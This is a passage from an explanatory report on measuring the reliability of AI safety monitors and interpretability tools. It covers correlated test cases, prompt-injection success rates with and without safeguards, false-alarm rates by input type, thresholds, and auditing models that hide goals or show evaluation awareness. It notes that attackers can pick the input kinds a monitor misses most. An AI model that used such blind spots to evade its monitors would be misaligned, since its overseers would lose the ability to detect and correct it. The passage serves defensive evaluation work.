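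$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$

where $n$ is the total number of tests and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same request. A correlation of 1 means that the monitor catches all the variants or misses all of them.

| Test set | Correlation | Effective number of tests | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 separate requests | None | 300 | 1.0% |
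| 30 requests in 10 wordings each | 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 30 requests in 10 wordings each | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1 request in 300 wordings | 1 | 1 | 95% |

In Anthropic's browser tests, an attacker made 10 attempts in each of 110 environments, and 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 running without safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the successes would have occurred in about 26 environments. They occurred in only 10, so attempts in the same environment tended to have the same result.

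With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attempt succeeded. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.27% on the success rate, but treating each environment as one test gives 2.7%. The best estimate of the bound lies between the two. Both figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, which testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who could adapt to the safeguards might succeed much more often.

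### Error rates for each kind of input

Now suppose a monitor receives a million harmless requests. It wrongly flags 0.1% of the short ones and 2% of the long ones.

| Kind of request | Number | False alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 |
| Long | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.29% | 2,900 |

Long requests are only 10% of the traffic but cause 69% of the false alarms. A developer who saw only the average of 0.29% wouldn't know that improving the monitor on long requests would help most. The average would also change if users sent a different mix of requests. If long requests grew to 30% of the traffic, the same monitor would raise 6,700 false alarms, more than twice as many as before.

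Most alarms would be false even if the monitor were good at finding attacks. If the traffic also included 100 real attacks and the monitor caught 90 of them, only 90 of 2,990 alarms would be correct, or about 3%. That may be acceptable if each alarm sends the request to a second, more careful check, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to suspend someone's account.

Ordinary users' inputs trigger false alarms, so it makes sense to weight the false alarm rate for each kind of input by its share of traffic. Misses need separate treatment because attackers can choose what kind of input to send. If a monitor misses 1% of attacks in short requests and 30% in long ones, an attacker who discovers this will use long ones. The miss rate for the worst kind of input is then a better guide than the average.

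### For and against fixed thresholds

The same score can mean different things for different tools, which makes a universal threshold hard to justify, even though regulators and auditors could apply one easily. The Jaccard index depends on the size of the circuit, the flip rate depends on the number and strength of the edits, and a worst-case score gets worse as researchers try more paraphrases. The acceptable score also depends on how the tool is used. A verbalizer that gives a useful lead a third of the time may be worth having for research but would be useless as the only monitor.

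A threshold can also encourage developers to choose an easier test. When Li and colleagues swapped words for synonyms, the strongest SAE features always stayed active but roughly 30% of the most active set changed, so a developer could pass or fail depending on which result they reported. Training a tool to pass could be worse, because the simplest way to make explanations stable is to make them less responsive to the model.

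Without a threshold, however, a developer can look at the results and then decide they are good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's tests of biological risk. He agrees with the company's decision but asks what higher score would have led to a different one. The same question applies to interpretability. If a developer accepts signs of evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts, would it also accept 60%?

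The best compromise is probably to set a threshold for each decision before running the test, and to justify it by the consequences of an error. A company might, for example, let a monitor block replies automatically only if it flags fewer than 0.5% of harmless requests of every listed kind. The company should also say what it will do if the monitor fails the test, such as sending alarms to a person instead. Checking nearby thresholds also helps. Priyadershi and colleagues chose 30% somewhat arbitrarily, but any threshold from just above zero to 50% would have picked out the same three stages.

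### When an unstable tool is still useful

An unstable tool can be more useful than a stable one if people check what it finds. Suppose one verbalizer is perfectly stable but never mentions a model's hidden goal, while another mentions it for 40% of the ways an auditor might word a scenario. If the auditor tries five wordings with the second verbalizer and the results are independent, the chance that at least one output mentions the goal is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%.

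Trying more wordings also produces more false leads. If each wording has a 10% chance of producing one, five wordings have a 41% chance of producing at least one. This is tolerable when the auditor can test each lead, but not when software acts on leads automatically. Results for different wordings are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller than 92% suggests.

Some evidence suggests that imperfect tools help in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with NLAs did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. In the driving study, SHAP could not supply the chain of causes that the standard describes, but it ranked the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of tested cases. Priyadershi and colleagues suggest using such methods to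 decide what to investigate first, as long as nobody presents the results as the causal evidence.

Combining tools helps most when they fail for different reasons. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same attacks as the first. A probe, an SAE and a verbalizer that all read the same layer may well share failures, because a change of wording that moves the activation affects all three. Anthropic's strongest safeguards for agents combine probes that inspect incoming material with a classifier that inspects the actions the agent is about to take. Even with checks at different points, developers have to measure how often both fail on the same attack.

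An auditor can therefore act on an unstable tool's finding once other evidence has confirmed it, as with the experiment that the model could not have run. If the tool finds nothing, she learns much less, because a different wording might have produced a finding. To treat that result as evidence of safety, she would need to know how often the tool detects similar known problems across the wordings, lengths and formats that the model will receive in use.
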